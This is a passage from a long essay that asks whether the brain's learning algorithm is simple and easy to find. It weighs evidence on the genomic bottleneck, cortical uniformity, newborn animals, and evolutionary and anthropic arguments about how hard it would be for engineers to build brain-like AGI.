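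Zador concludes that evolution stores much of the outcome in advance, as compressed rules for wiring the brain. He calls this compression through the genome the "genomic bottleneck." If he is right about people too, premise 2 is incomplete, because an engineer who copied only the brain's learning rule would lack the starting structure that lets animals learn so quickly.

Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested whether a finished skill can fit through such a bottleneck. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, then trained a much smaller network, the "genome," to reproduce its connections. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, much as molecules on the surfaces of real neurons help them find their partners. The researchers rebuilt the large network from this output, trained it a little more, refitted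 the small network to the result, and repeated the cycle 500 times. They then measured how well the large network recognized digits when it was rebuilt from the small one, before any further training.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy after full ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
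| Color photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random connections gets about 10% accuracy on either task. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths that the small network had produced for the digits, accuracy fell to chance, so it depended on which connections had which strengths. In the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost perfectly from the first game.

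These results weaken the argument that the brain must learn nearly everything because the genome can't list its connections. A set of rules far too small to list a network's connections can still specify a network that works. A short description can still be hard for people to understand, though. The 1,973 numbers in the 322-fold case would fit on a few pages, but it would be hard to work out from them how to tell a 3 from an 8.

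The experiments are a long way from a human brain, though. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that listing the cortex's connections would take five to six orders of magnitude more information than the genome contains, whereas they compressed their networks by two to three. They argue that the method should scale well, because the smallest workable genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. But artificial networks are highly redundant, and other methods can remove 90% of a network's connections with little loss of performance. Unlike evolution, the procedure also passes on what each generation learned.

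More importantly for premise 2, the compressed networks started at a higher level but then improved no faster than the others. The genome for digits didn't help networks learn to recognize clothing, and even slowed them slightly. In the photograph task, however, the early layers did carry over to a new task, and a network that started with a compressed first layer reached 50% accuracy in about two-thirds of the training time that direct copying required. So compression can preserve some general structure, but the experiments mostly show a head start on one skill. That is a better model of a colt than of a child who will grow up to do science. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, Zador says that humans are an exception to much of what he says about animals. He has also come around to Hiesinger's view that growth matters, and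 is working on networks that grow by applying simple rules repeatedly.

### Six million years

Another argument for simplicity is that evolution had little time to add anything complicated to the human brain. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees to 5.5–6.3 million years ago, or about 240,000 generations at 25 years each. By comparison, Erdil notes that antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to become common among bacteria in a laboratory, even though it is extremely valuable to them.

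The genetic difference is small too, but its size depends on what people count. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen takes 125 million differing base pairs, or 250 million bits, and supposes that half of them concern the brain. That half would hold as much information as 25 million English words, about 30 times the length of the King James Bible. He thinks a group of specialists could together understand it. *MUMmer4*, a paper on software for comparing genomes, reports differences at 1.93% of the 2.78 billion bases the software could match, or about 54 million. Yoo and colleagues report that 12.5–27.3% of an ape genome doesn't line up one-to-one with another's, but the range covers several species and partly reflects the difficulty of matching repetitive DNA.

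Most of these differences probably have no effect. About half of the 54 million would have arisen in the chimpanzee lineage, and if a tenth of the rest fall in DNA that matters, about 2.7 million changes remain. A list of these changes and their positions would take up 4 or 5 megabytes, and it would cover the whole body, not just the brain. This rough estimate leaves out duplicated and rearranged DNA, some of which may be important. Yoo and colleagues list several human-only genes, such as *SRGAP2C*, that other researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. Duplicated genes would add very little to the list, though, because each can be described as a copy of an existing gene.

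The last step to human intelligence was probably short, but the whole design may still be complex, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to work on what humans share with other animals. Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamentally new principle that a mouse's lacks. He concludes that the gap between a mouse and a person may be smaller than the gap between the AI of 2019 and a mouse. Nielsen guesses the opposite, that the most interesting principles lie in the part that is uniquely human, though he admits this may be human chauvinism. If Zador is right, the short time since humans and chimpanzees split is encouraging mainly about the step from chimpanzee-level to human-level AI.

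The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has found evidence that supports Zador's view. She and her colleagues dissolve brains into a uniform soup and count the cell nuclei in samples of it. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reports that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of that size, and calls it a scaled-up primate brain. An elephant has about three times as many neurons, but nearly all of them are in its cerebellum, and its cortex has only about a third as many as a human's. If neuron counts explain human intelligence, the count in the cortex must be what matters. But neuron counts can't show whether the neurons still learn in the same way, because a small change to the learning rule wouldn't affect the counts.

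Culture explains much of what people can do that chimpanzees can't. Humans lived for well over 200,000 years before any of them farmed or wrote, so a human brain alone was not enough to produce science. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better on social tasks such as learning a solution by watching someone else. A modest genetic change that made people better at learning from one another could therefore have had enormous effects over many generations.

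This makes it easier to believe that the genetic step was small, but it weakens Byrnes's argument, which relies on a single brain design having invented everything. No single brain invented farming, science and rockets, and most of what a rocket engineer knows came from other people. A machine that ran the brain's algorithm could get that knowledge from a library, provided it also had whatever makes children so good at learning from others.

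### Which skills evolution refined

The genome may also contribute more to some skills than to others. In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He explained this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, by arguing that evolution had refined perception and movement over a very long time, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and only seemed hard because people were still bad at it.

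Erdil adds that evolution is likely to have optimized a skill only if the skill is old and has also made a large difference to survival or reproduction. He uses variation among people as a clue. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, which suggests that evolution has done little to optimize mathematics. In his 2025 essay he predicts that AI will reach human level first where it has the most data and where people's inherited algorithms are weakest. He expects AI to automate scientific reasoning before skilled physical work, although a 2023 study of language models and jobs had treated scientific skills as a protection against automation. His 2024 list of early candidates for automation also includes software engineering and parts of senior management, and he places plumbing and surgery later.

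If Erdil is right, much of the brain's most intricate inherited design serves skills that transformative AI could do without, since an AI that did all of a scientist's reasoning might qualify even if it couldn't load a dishwasher. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* disputes the premise, arguing that nobody has tested the paradox and that the pattern appears because researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Vision is one of the oldest skills, yet computers suddenly got much better at recognizing objects around 2012. The essay also doubts that a machine can have abstract reasoning without the older abilities beneath it. It suggests that AI reasons well where it can get quick, accurate feedback, as in chess, and poorly in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research.

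The recent proofs by AI, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, fit Erdil's predicted order. They fit the essay's explanation equally well, because a computer can check a proof. Open-ended research is a better test, since Erdil predicts that AI will master it fairly early and the essay doesn't. OpenAI's agents still don't do most of a scientist's work, but the company estimates that the share of short research tasks they complete alone has doubled since March, which favors his prediction.

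## Whether the cortex runs one algorithm and learns from scratch

Byrnes's case for a simple algorithm relies more on the cortex than on the size of the genome. He makes two claims about the cortex that people often merge. The first is cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every region runs much the same algorithm. The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed it in 1978 after noticing that the regions for touch, hearing, movement and language have much the same layers, cell types and connections. The second is that the cortex learns from scratch, and so is useless to the animal at first.

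### How the claims are related

Different parts of an adult's cortex do very different jobs. If they all run the same algorithm, the obvious explanation is that they learned from different inputs. A transformer, a type of neural network, can similarly learn to produce text, images, music or robot movements, depending on its training data. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes writes that he can't see how a uniform cortex could work without learning from scratch.

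The genome could also give every region the same learning rule but different starting connections, so that one patch was partly prepared for faces and another for speech. Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed networks recognized digits before any training, so a short set of wiring rules can provide this kind of head start. Uniformity therefore makes learning from scratch more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

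Learning from scratch does not imply uniformity. Byrnes notes that the cortex could run 50,000 very different algorithms, each in a different place, and still learn from scratch, as long as each started out useless. An engineer would then have to work out all 50,000. So only uniformity directly supports the premise that the brain's algorithm is simple. Learning from scratch matters to an engineer because it would mean that the cortex contains no inborn knowledge that a machine would also need.

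A cortex that learns from scratch can still inherit a lot, including its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast each part learns. An animal can also acquire an instinct by learning. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but doesn't encode how to sing one. Every bird of the species would learn a similar song by trial and error, without a teacher. So evidence that a behavior is innate doesn't show that the cortex encoded it at birth.

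### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

In the best-known experiments on uniformity, from 2000, Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibers from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. They left the pathway from the thalamus to the cortex intact, so it carried signals from the eye to the auditory cortex. When the ferrets grew up, neurons there responded to lines at particular angles, and neighboring neurons preferred similar angles, as they do in visual cortex, although the map of angles was less orderly than a normal one. The connections between neurons within the auditory cortex had also come to look more like those of visual cortex, even though the surgery had not touched them.

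In a second experiment, the researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets could still detect lights on the rewired side after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay there. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets still responded to sounds but mostly failed to detect the lights, so that cortex had been helping them see.

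Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but interpret them narrowly. The ferrets only had to notice a light, which doesn't require a map of angles, so nobody showed that they used the map to see. The auditory and visual areas also have similar circuits to begin with. In both, signals from the thalamus arrive in the fourth layer, where loops of neurons amplify them and inhibition from neighboring cells sharpens them. Makin and Krakauer leave open whether visual input would have had the same effect in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and lacks some of these features. They quote the original researchers' conclusion that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality."

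Makin and Krakauer present this as an argument against reorganization, by which they mean a region taking on a computation it couldn't do before. But if the auditory cortex didn't need a new computation to process images, then it was already doing something close to what the visual cortex does. That is Mountcastle's hypothesis, at least for the senses. The ferret experiments don't show whether it extends to the areas that matter most for science and planning.

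### Blindness, deafness and stroke

People who believe in a general-purpose cortex also cite studies of those born blind. Early brain scans showed activity in their visual cortex as they read braille, and in one study magnetic stimulation at the back of the head doubled their reading errors. Makin and Krakauer find the second result suspicious, because stimulating the back of the head disrupted reading more than stimulating the brain's touch area for the hand. Magnetic pulses also affect tissue beyond the spot they are aimed at.

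Later studies found these effects mainly in higher visual areas, many of which respond to touch and sound in sighted people too. The areas also keep their specialties. For example, an area that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people to body shapes they feel with their hands. Some children born with cataracts had them removed as late as age 12 and could make out some things immediately. They also experienced the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make two equal bars look unequal. This would be surprising if other senses had taken over their visual cortex.

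Experiments on deaf cats show the same pattern. Cooling a patch of cortex switches it off temporarily. In hearing cats, cooling one patch of higher auditory cortex stopped them from locating sounds on the opposite side, but they could still locate lights. In cats deafened soon after birth, cooling the same patch almost eliminated their ability to locate lights. The patch was still used to locate things, but by sight instead of hearing. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, where signals from the ears first arrive, didn't affect the deaf cats' vision.

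Makin and Krakauer make a good case that the cortex has a structural blueprint and that no part of it can take on an arbitrary new job at any age, but this is weaker evidence against uniformity than it appears. Byrnes thinks genes set the long-range wiring of the cortex. If a patch gets information about position and sends its output to the circuits that turn the head, it will probably learn to locate things whichever sense supplies the information. Two patches with different wiring could therefore keep different jobs for life while running the same algorithm. The results of the human and cat studies roughly fit both one algorithm with fixed wiring and many algorithms, so they remove some of the popular evidence for uniformity but add little evidence against it.

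Strokes around the time of birth are harder for Byrnes to explain. Some infants recover fully, as he points out, but Makin and Krakauer report that recovery is often poor and that most patients have lifelong disabilities. Language is a partial exception. When a stroke destroys the language areas on the left, the matching areas on the right often take over, but those areas also help with language in healthy people. If patches of cortex were interchangeable, infants should recover better than this. But large strokes also destroy long-range fibers, so the surviving cortex may be able to learn the lost skills but lack the connections it needs.

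### Cell types and a cubic millimeter of mouse

Anatomists can now compare regions in far more detail than Mountcastle could. A cell atlas sorts brain cells into types by which genes are active in them. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute sorted almost 24,000 cells from two distant parts of the mouse cortex, one for vision and one for planning movements. Nearly all the types of inhibitory neuron, which quiet other neurons, were in both areas. But most types of excitatory neuron, which include the cells that send signals to other parts of the brain, were in only one.

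Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared eight areas of the human cortex in 2023. They found the same 24 broad classes of cell in every area, but the proportions and the finer cell types differed. The primary visual cortex stood out for its larger fourth layer and some specialized inhibitory neurons. Some of the differences between areas in excitatory neurons probably reflect where each cell sends its signals, which Byrnes would count as wiring. Knowing which genes are active in two cells doesn't show whether they also learn by different rules.

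In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a wiring diagram of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what a neuron responded to with what it connected to. Neurons that responded to similar features were more likely to be connected, even after the researchers accounted for how close together the neurons' branches ran. This held within layers, between layers and across several visual areas.

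That is a repeated rule of the kind Mountcastle would have hoped for, but all the tissue came from visual areas, so it can't show whether motor or prefrontal cortex follows the same rule. The data also come from an adult brain at one point in time, so they don't show how the synapses got their strengths. The researchers found a similar pattern in artificial networks they had trained on a simple classification task. Since such different systems produce this pattern, many learning rules probably can. Finding it throughout the cortex would therefore be only modest evidence that the whole cortex uses a single learning rule.

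### From three layers to six

Some older parts of the cortex, including the hippocampus, which is important for memory, have only about three layers instead of six. Byrnes treats this apparent problem for uniformity as evidence for it, because intermediate kinds of cortex form a gradual transition from three layers to six. He compares this to a learning network, which can still learn at every step as an engineer gradually shrinks some of its layers until they vanish. By contrast, no series of useful programs, each slightly different from the last, connects a program that sorts a list to one that solves logic puzzles. Byrnes infers that three-layer and six-layer cortex are variations on a single learning algorithm.

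A large atlas supports him on the anatomy. In 2021 Zizhen Yao and colleagues profiled about 1.3 million cells from the mouse cortex and hippocampal region. They found that the hippocampal region has counterparts of all the major classes of excitatory neuron in six-layer cortex, and that cell types change gradually across the cortical sheet.

But gradual change in anatomy can hide a difference in function. In the retina, the mix of two kinds of light-sensitive cells, cones and rods, changes gradually with distance from the center. Yet cones handle color and bright light, while rods handle dim light and pass their signals through partly separate circuits. The added layers of the cortex could similarly do a second kind of computation that is gradually added to the first. Byrnes's argument therefore makes it likely that all cortex has something in common, but doesn't show that the common part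 is what makes people intelligent.

Brains with different anatomy can also support similar abilities. Birds' equivalent of the cortex is arranged mostly in clusters of cells instead of six layers, yet crows make tools and plan ahead. Anatomy is therefore a loose guide to computation, and similar layouts might support different abilities. Even Hawkins doesn't think the cortex's regions are identical. Byrnes quotes him as saying that the question is how much they share, and that the evidence suggests a huge amount.

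### Newborns and the brainstem

If the cortex learns from scratch, some other part of the brain must produce a newborn's useful unlearned behavior. Blumberg and Adolph (2023), in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, argue that the brainstem does, because the cortex can't yet control movement. A rat's motor cortex connects to the spinal cord within days of birth but doesn't begin to control movement for at least another three weeks. Until then its neurons fire after a movement, so they are sensing it rather than causing it. In kittens younger than 60 days, electrically stimulating the motor cortex produced movement at only 5% of the sites tested, compared with about 67% at around 12 weeks. But stimulating part of the midbrain moved a kitten's eyes, limbs and whiskers two days after birth.

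Researchers can't run these experiments on human infants, but strokes are a rough substitute. An adult who has a stroke in the motor cortex is often paralyzed immediately. But a newborn with similar damage shows no detectable movement problem, and the disability typically doesn't appear for at least six months. Blumberg and Adolph estimate that the human cortex begins to control movement at three to six months.

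In *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023) reply that the cortex may influence an infant's eye movements weakly from the start and gradually gain control. They point out that scans of infants six months old or younger show the main cortical networks in place, with areas that respond to faces, speech and social cues. They also concede that their proposal, like Blumberg and Adolph's, goes well beyond the data.

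Blumberg and Adolph have the better evidence about movement, and it fits Byrnes's definition well, since a cortex that can't affect behavior can't be useful to the animal. But an engineer needs a stronger definition, because a cortex could contain plenty of inborn knowledge about faces and still be useless until its connections to the muscles matured. The face areas in infants' brains don't show that such knowledge exists, because by three months a baby has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn. To find out, researchers would have to examine the cortex before it has had anything to learn from.

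### Patterns before experience

When some animals first open their eyes, their visual cortex already has neurons that respond most strongly to lines at particular angles. A reader of Byrnes's post raises this as an objection to the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, and asks why evolution wouldn't give it a head start on something as common as an edge. Before the eyes open, waves of activity spontaneously sweep across the retina, and Byrnes's post suggests that the cortex could be learning from them as if they were images. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because finding structure at birth can't refute it if any such structure might have been learned in the womb.

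Brain organoids, which are small balls of brain tissue grown from stem cells, avoid this problem because they have no eyes, ears or body. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues placed slices of human organoids on a chip with 26,400 recording sites. The tissue fired in bursts that lasted a few tenths of a second. On average, 28% of the neurons fired in every burst, in a fairly consistent order. Mouse organoids and slices of newborn mouse cortex did much the same. When the researchers separated mouse neurons and the cells reconnected haphazardly in flat cultures, they fired in bursts but without a consistent order.

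UC Santa Cruz (2025), where several of the researchers work, described the finding as evidence that the brain is "preconfigured with instructions about how to navigate and interact with the world." The experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. The comparison with flat cultures is good evidence that normal growth gives a network its own rhythm and order before any experience. But nobody showed that the sequences correspond to anything in the world, and a sequence can repeat without representing anything. Byrnes allows for inborn architecture, so the finding is compatible with learning from scratch. It is mainly evidence against the view that the newborn cortex is wired at random.

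Byrnes also argues that random wiring forces some circuits to learn from scratch. The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny neurons called granule cells, which combine incoming signals in many different ways. He thinks each cell receives a largely random selection of nearby signals, since the genome is too small to specify them all. In a similar structure in fruit flies, the connections differ even between genetically identical animals. Evolution can't build in rules for how the next layer of neurons should use randomly mixed signals, so that layer has to learn. The argument is convincing for the cerebellum, which an AGI may not need. It is weaker for the cortex, where neighboring input cells often respond to similar things, so the next layer could start with a rough plan even if the exact connections were random.

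### Chicks raised in virtual worlds

Newborn chicks offer a cleaner test, because they can walk on their first day and researchers can control everything they see. Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with two screens. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that rocked through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first thing they see and try to stay near it. In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and a new one on the other, and measured which the chick spent more time near. The chicks recognized their object from 11 new ranges of viewpoints, even when the new view looked less like the old one, pixel by pixel, than the unfamiliar object did.

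People have taken feats like this as evidence of inborn knowledge. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested that inference in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. They rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, recorded 10,000 images from each as a simulated animal moved around, and trained neural networks on those images alone, starting from random connections. The networks also learned to recognize the object from new angles. Those that learned by treating successive images as related succeeded and failed on many of the same views as the chicks. A week of looking at one object evidently provides more information than it seems to, because every turn of the head gives a new view.

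The comparison favored the networks in one respect, because the researchers tested what each network had learned by training a simple classifier on top of it with some of the labeled test images. The chicks had no such help. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals* reports a less encouraging result. Chicks raised with one object on one background could all pick out the object against new backgrounds, but none of the artificial chicks raised the same way could. Recognizing objects from new angles therefore doesn't require inborn knowledge of objects, but ordinary learning algorithms still lack something that chicks have.

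Another experiment suggests that some knowledge is innate. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised chicks in a virtual world where objects that went out of sight jumped to a different place. The chicks saw thousands of these impossible events and no normal ones, but when tested, they still searched as if a hidden object stays where it went. Wood and colleagues conclude that this expectation develops before hatching and that contrary experience doesn't remove it. A researcher writing in The Conversation reports that chicks that had felt only smooth objects in the dark preferred a smooth cube to a bumpy one the first time they saw the two, so they could match touch to sight without practice.

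A system that simply adapted to its experience would have learned that hidden objects jump. Byrnes's theory can accommodate the result if the expectation comes from the chick's brainstem, which has its own visual system and controls much of a young bird's behavior. That may well be right, but the behavior alone doesn't show which part of the brain produced it. Researchers could test this by disabling the chick's equivalent of the cortex and repeating the experiment. If the chicks stopped expecting hidden objects to stay put, that would be strong evidence against learning from scratch.

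### What a builder would have to copy

If both claims are true, an engineer needs to find one learning rule, copy the large-scale wiring and supply the right experience and rewards. If the cortex is uniform but starts out with useful connections, the engineer still needs to find only one rule and could make up for the missing connections with extra training. But if the machine then needed a thousand times as much experience as a child, the brain's algorithm would lose much of its appeal, including Byrnes's low estimate of the cost. If the chicks' knowledge of objects turns out to be in the brainstem, engineers may have to add it to the short list of inborn drives and signals that Byrnes thinks an AGI needs.

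A cortex that learned from scratch but wasn't uniform would be much worse for the simple-core view. Neuroscientists know most about the visual cortex, and understanding it might then be little help in understanding the prefrontal cortex. The evidence for a shared algorithm is strongest in the sensory areas, which do the kind of work that AI was already good at before it could do research.

The strongest evidence against uniformity would be a difference in how regions learn. Byrnes can treat differences in layers and cell types as settings of one algorithm, like a network's learning rate, but if every difference counts as a setting, the hypothesis can't be refuted. He does offer a version that could be refuted, which is that a researcher who really understood one area of the cortex would be well on the way to understanding all the others. This would be wrong if the rule that explained learning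 in one area had to be replaced, not just adjusted, to explain learning in another.

The hippocampus, which Byrnes includes in the cortex, may use a different learning rule from other parts of the cortex. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues found that a single strong electrical event could be enough to make a neuron in a mouse's hippocampus respond to a particular place from then on, by strengthening inputs active seconds before or after the event. In classic experiments on other parts of the cortex, synapses changed only after many repetitions of signals arriving within tens of milliseconds of each other. A defender of uniformity could call this the same rule with a different time window, and neurons elsewhere may turn out to learn in both ways.

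In the prefrontal version of the ferret experiment, researchers would route visual signals into a newborn animal's prefrontal cortex, provide the same kind of input connections that the auditory cortex had, and see whether a map of angles developed. If none did, differences in input and wiring would no longer be a good explanation.

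## How hard a simple algorithm can be to find

Even if the whole cortex runs one learning rule that could be described well in a page, somebody would still have to find that rule. How hard this is depends on how many wrong candidates there are, how quickly people can rule them out, and what hints they get along the way.

### Counting the candidates

A program n bits long is one of 2^n possible strings, so each added bit doubles the number of candidates. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of 100 bits. A machine that tested 10^18 strings every second would need about 40,000 years to test them all, and about 41 million years to test all the 110-bit strings. A kilobyte, less than a page of code, is 8,000 bits and allows about 10^2408 strings. Most of these aren't working programs, but there are still far too many working ones to test.

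The tests would also be much slower than that, because a learning algorithm has to learn before anyone can judge it. If a fair test takes the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in thirty years, the compute used in the largest training run of late 2026, an estimated 10^27 FLOP, would be enough for a thousand tests, or every program about ten bits long. Under Byrnes's much lower estimate of the brain's computation, the same compute would be enough for 20,000 tests, or every program about fourteen bits long.

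Even tiny programs can be hard to search through. The Busy Beaver problem is to find how much a program of a given size can do before it stops, and *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* mentions that nobody had yet solved it for programs with five internal states. There are only about 17 trillion such programs, so 44 bits are enough to specify any one of them. An online group settled the five-state case in 2024, 62 years after the mathematician Tibor Radó posed the problem.

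The number of candidate programs exaggerates the difficulty in one way, because any program that works will do. If one in a million kilobyte-long programs learned as well as a child does, random guessing would find one after about a million tries. Nobody knows the real proportion. Cannell's examples of different algorithms that developed cortex-like features suggest that many programs may work, but those features were for vision and similar tasks, and programs capable of general intelligence may be rarer.

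### What narrows the search

Researchers find algorithms without trying every possible string, because partial successes guide their search. In the same way, a lock with ten dials has 10 billion combinations, but a thief needs at most 100 tries if each dial clicks at the right digit. Backpropagation solved small problems in the 1980s, and those successes kept a few researchers working on it until they had enough data and hardware for large ones.

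It is less clear whether the brain's algorithm would suddenly start working when nearly complete. If, as Byrnes expects, a brain-like system looks useless until it is nearly finished, researchers who have most of the algorithm may see hardly any benefit from it, which makes the rest harder to find. If performance instead improves noticeably as researchers get more of the algorithm right, the search is easier, but progress should be more gradual than he predicts. The search could be easier and progress still sudden only if something other than performance guides the researchers.

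He thinks neuroscience and theory will. The researchers he considers most likely to succeed know what useful algorithms generally look like, know the neuroscience and psychology, and look for places where these fit together. This has worked at least once. In the 1980s computer scientists developed temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the gap between the reward it expected and what it now expects. In 1997 the neuroscientists Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys largely matches this gap. Because the rule was already known, researchers could recognize it in the recordings instead of having to work it out from them.

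In principle, data about the brain can greatly narrow the search. A hundred independent facts, each ruling out half of the remaining candidates, would be enough to pick one program out of 10^30. But a fact rules out a candidate only if somebody can work out what the candidate predicts, which is usually not possible for facts like "this layer contains more of one cell type".

### What evolution's success shows

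Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that because natural selection produced human intelligence without theory or foresight, engineers, who have both, should be able to produce it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines two versions of this argument. One is that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer. The other is that a problem solved by blind trial and error can't be extremely hard.

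Rerunning evolution looks infeasible without big shortcuts. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10^25 neurons are alive at any one time, based on 10^24 in insects and a tenfold increase to cover other animals. Simulating a billion years of their activity within a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, and the fastest computer in 2012 did 10^16. They calculate that even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. Engineers could skip much of the work, since a lot of evolution went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, but Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether this would cut the computation by 5 orders of magnitude or 25.

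The remaining argument is that the problem can't be very hard, and they raise an objection to it that most people using the argument had ignored. If intelligence were so hard to evolve that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produced it, the inhabitants of that planet would still see that evolution had succeeded, exactly as they would if it succeeded nearly everywhere, because the planets where it failed have no intelligent observers. So we may be unable to infer anything about how likely humans were to evolve from the bare fact that they did.

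Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at your room number, and seeing the number then makes the odds even again.

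The self-indication assumption all but rules out the hard scenario for evolution, since easy evolution would produce 10^1000 times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve, even if the biological evidence strongly suggested that it was. They recognize that many people will find this too much to conclude from almost no evidence. If you start with any nonzero probability that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, the assumption also makes that certain.

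Under the self-sampling assumption, people have to look for evidence that the selection effect can't produce. All observers will find that intelligence evolved once, in their own ancestors, but they won't necessarily find clever animals on other branches of the tree of life, as humans have. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses use tools and have good memories. Crows split from our line about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split off about 100 million years ago, seem roughly comparable to great apes. If getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's abilities took extraordinary luck, similar abilities would be very unlikely to have evolved several times on one planet.

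This limits the objection but doesn't remove it. Slides by Shulman, published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, list the remaining possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. Intelligence at the level of a crow or a chimpanzee may instead be easy to evolve, while going further is very hard. Or the wormlike ancestor may have had a lucky brain design, unusually easy to build on. Shulman and Bostrom compare this last possibility to eyes, which evolved many times in very different forms but always with light-sensitive proteins and control genes that the common ancestor already had. Crows and octopuses might also be clever in a way that doesn't scale up, as chess programs are.

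No other animal has independently reached the human level, but humans may have prevented it. They drove the other human species to extinction and became the dominant tool users, so the first species to reach that level may usually prevent a second from doing so.

The timing of human evolution also gives some evidence about how many hard steps it required. Hanson imagines people who have an hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and who are heard from only if they succeed. Even a lock that would normally take a million years will have taken them a fraction of an hour, so we can learn little from their times about how hard the hard locks were, but we can learn something about how many there were. If there are n hard steps, the chance that a successful planet finished them within a fraction f of the available time is f^n. Earth probably has about 1.1 billion habitable years left,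 so humans appeared after about 80% of the time. With seven hard steps, only 21% of successful planets would have finished that early, and with hundreds of steps practically none would. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step happened in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees split.

Still, a single change could have been enough to make human thought hard to reach, and if that change was a one-in-a-trillion accident, we could not tell from the evidence about crows or the timing of evolution. "Not extremely hard for evolution" is also a low standard, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals to work with. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that we would need separate evidence about engineers to conclude that they will succeed before long.

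Evolution's success is even weaker evidence that the answer is simple, because selection keeps whatever works, whether or not an engineer could have thought of it. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used artificial selection to evolve a circuit that told two tones apart with only 37 logic gates, which seemed too few for the job. The circuit relied on odd physical side effects and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Byrnes cites it as a reason to expect that parts of the brain work in ways nobody will ever fully explain.

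### Why nobody has found it yet

Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano the objection that if a far better kind of AI were possible, somebody looking for profit should have found it already. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier are rare in lucrative technologies. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the 2025 "torpedo" baseball bat, whose thickest part is closer to the hands, and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also cites the study of cause and effect from statistical data, which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework.

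The suitcase and the bat are poor analogies for AI because hardly anyone was looking for them, and once somebody had the idea, a prototype took days. AI companies, whereas, spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year and employ many of the people most likely to find something new. The chain reaction was also less overdue than it looks, because Leo Szilard thought of it in 1933, a year after the discovery of the neutron, and physicists had found a suitable element by early 1939. Causal inference is the best of these examples, because capable people worked on the problem and kept missing a compact answer.

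Byrnes's strongest answer is the cortex itself. He thinks it shows that a better learning algorithm exists, so people's failure to find one so far can only mean that the search is hard. This is a good reply to someone who infers that there is nothing to find. But it doesn't show that people will find the algorithm soon, and the more effort they spend without success, the harder the problem probably is.

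### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

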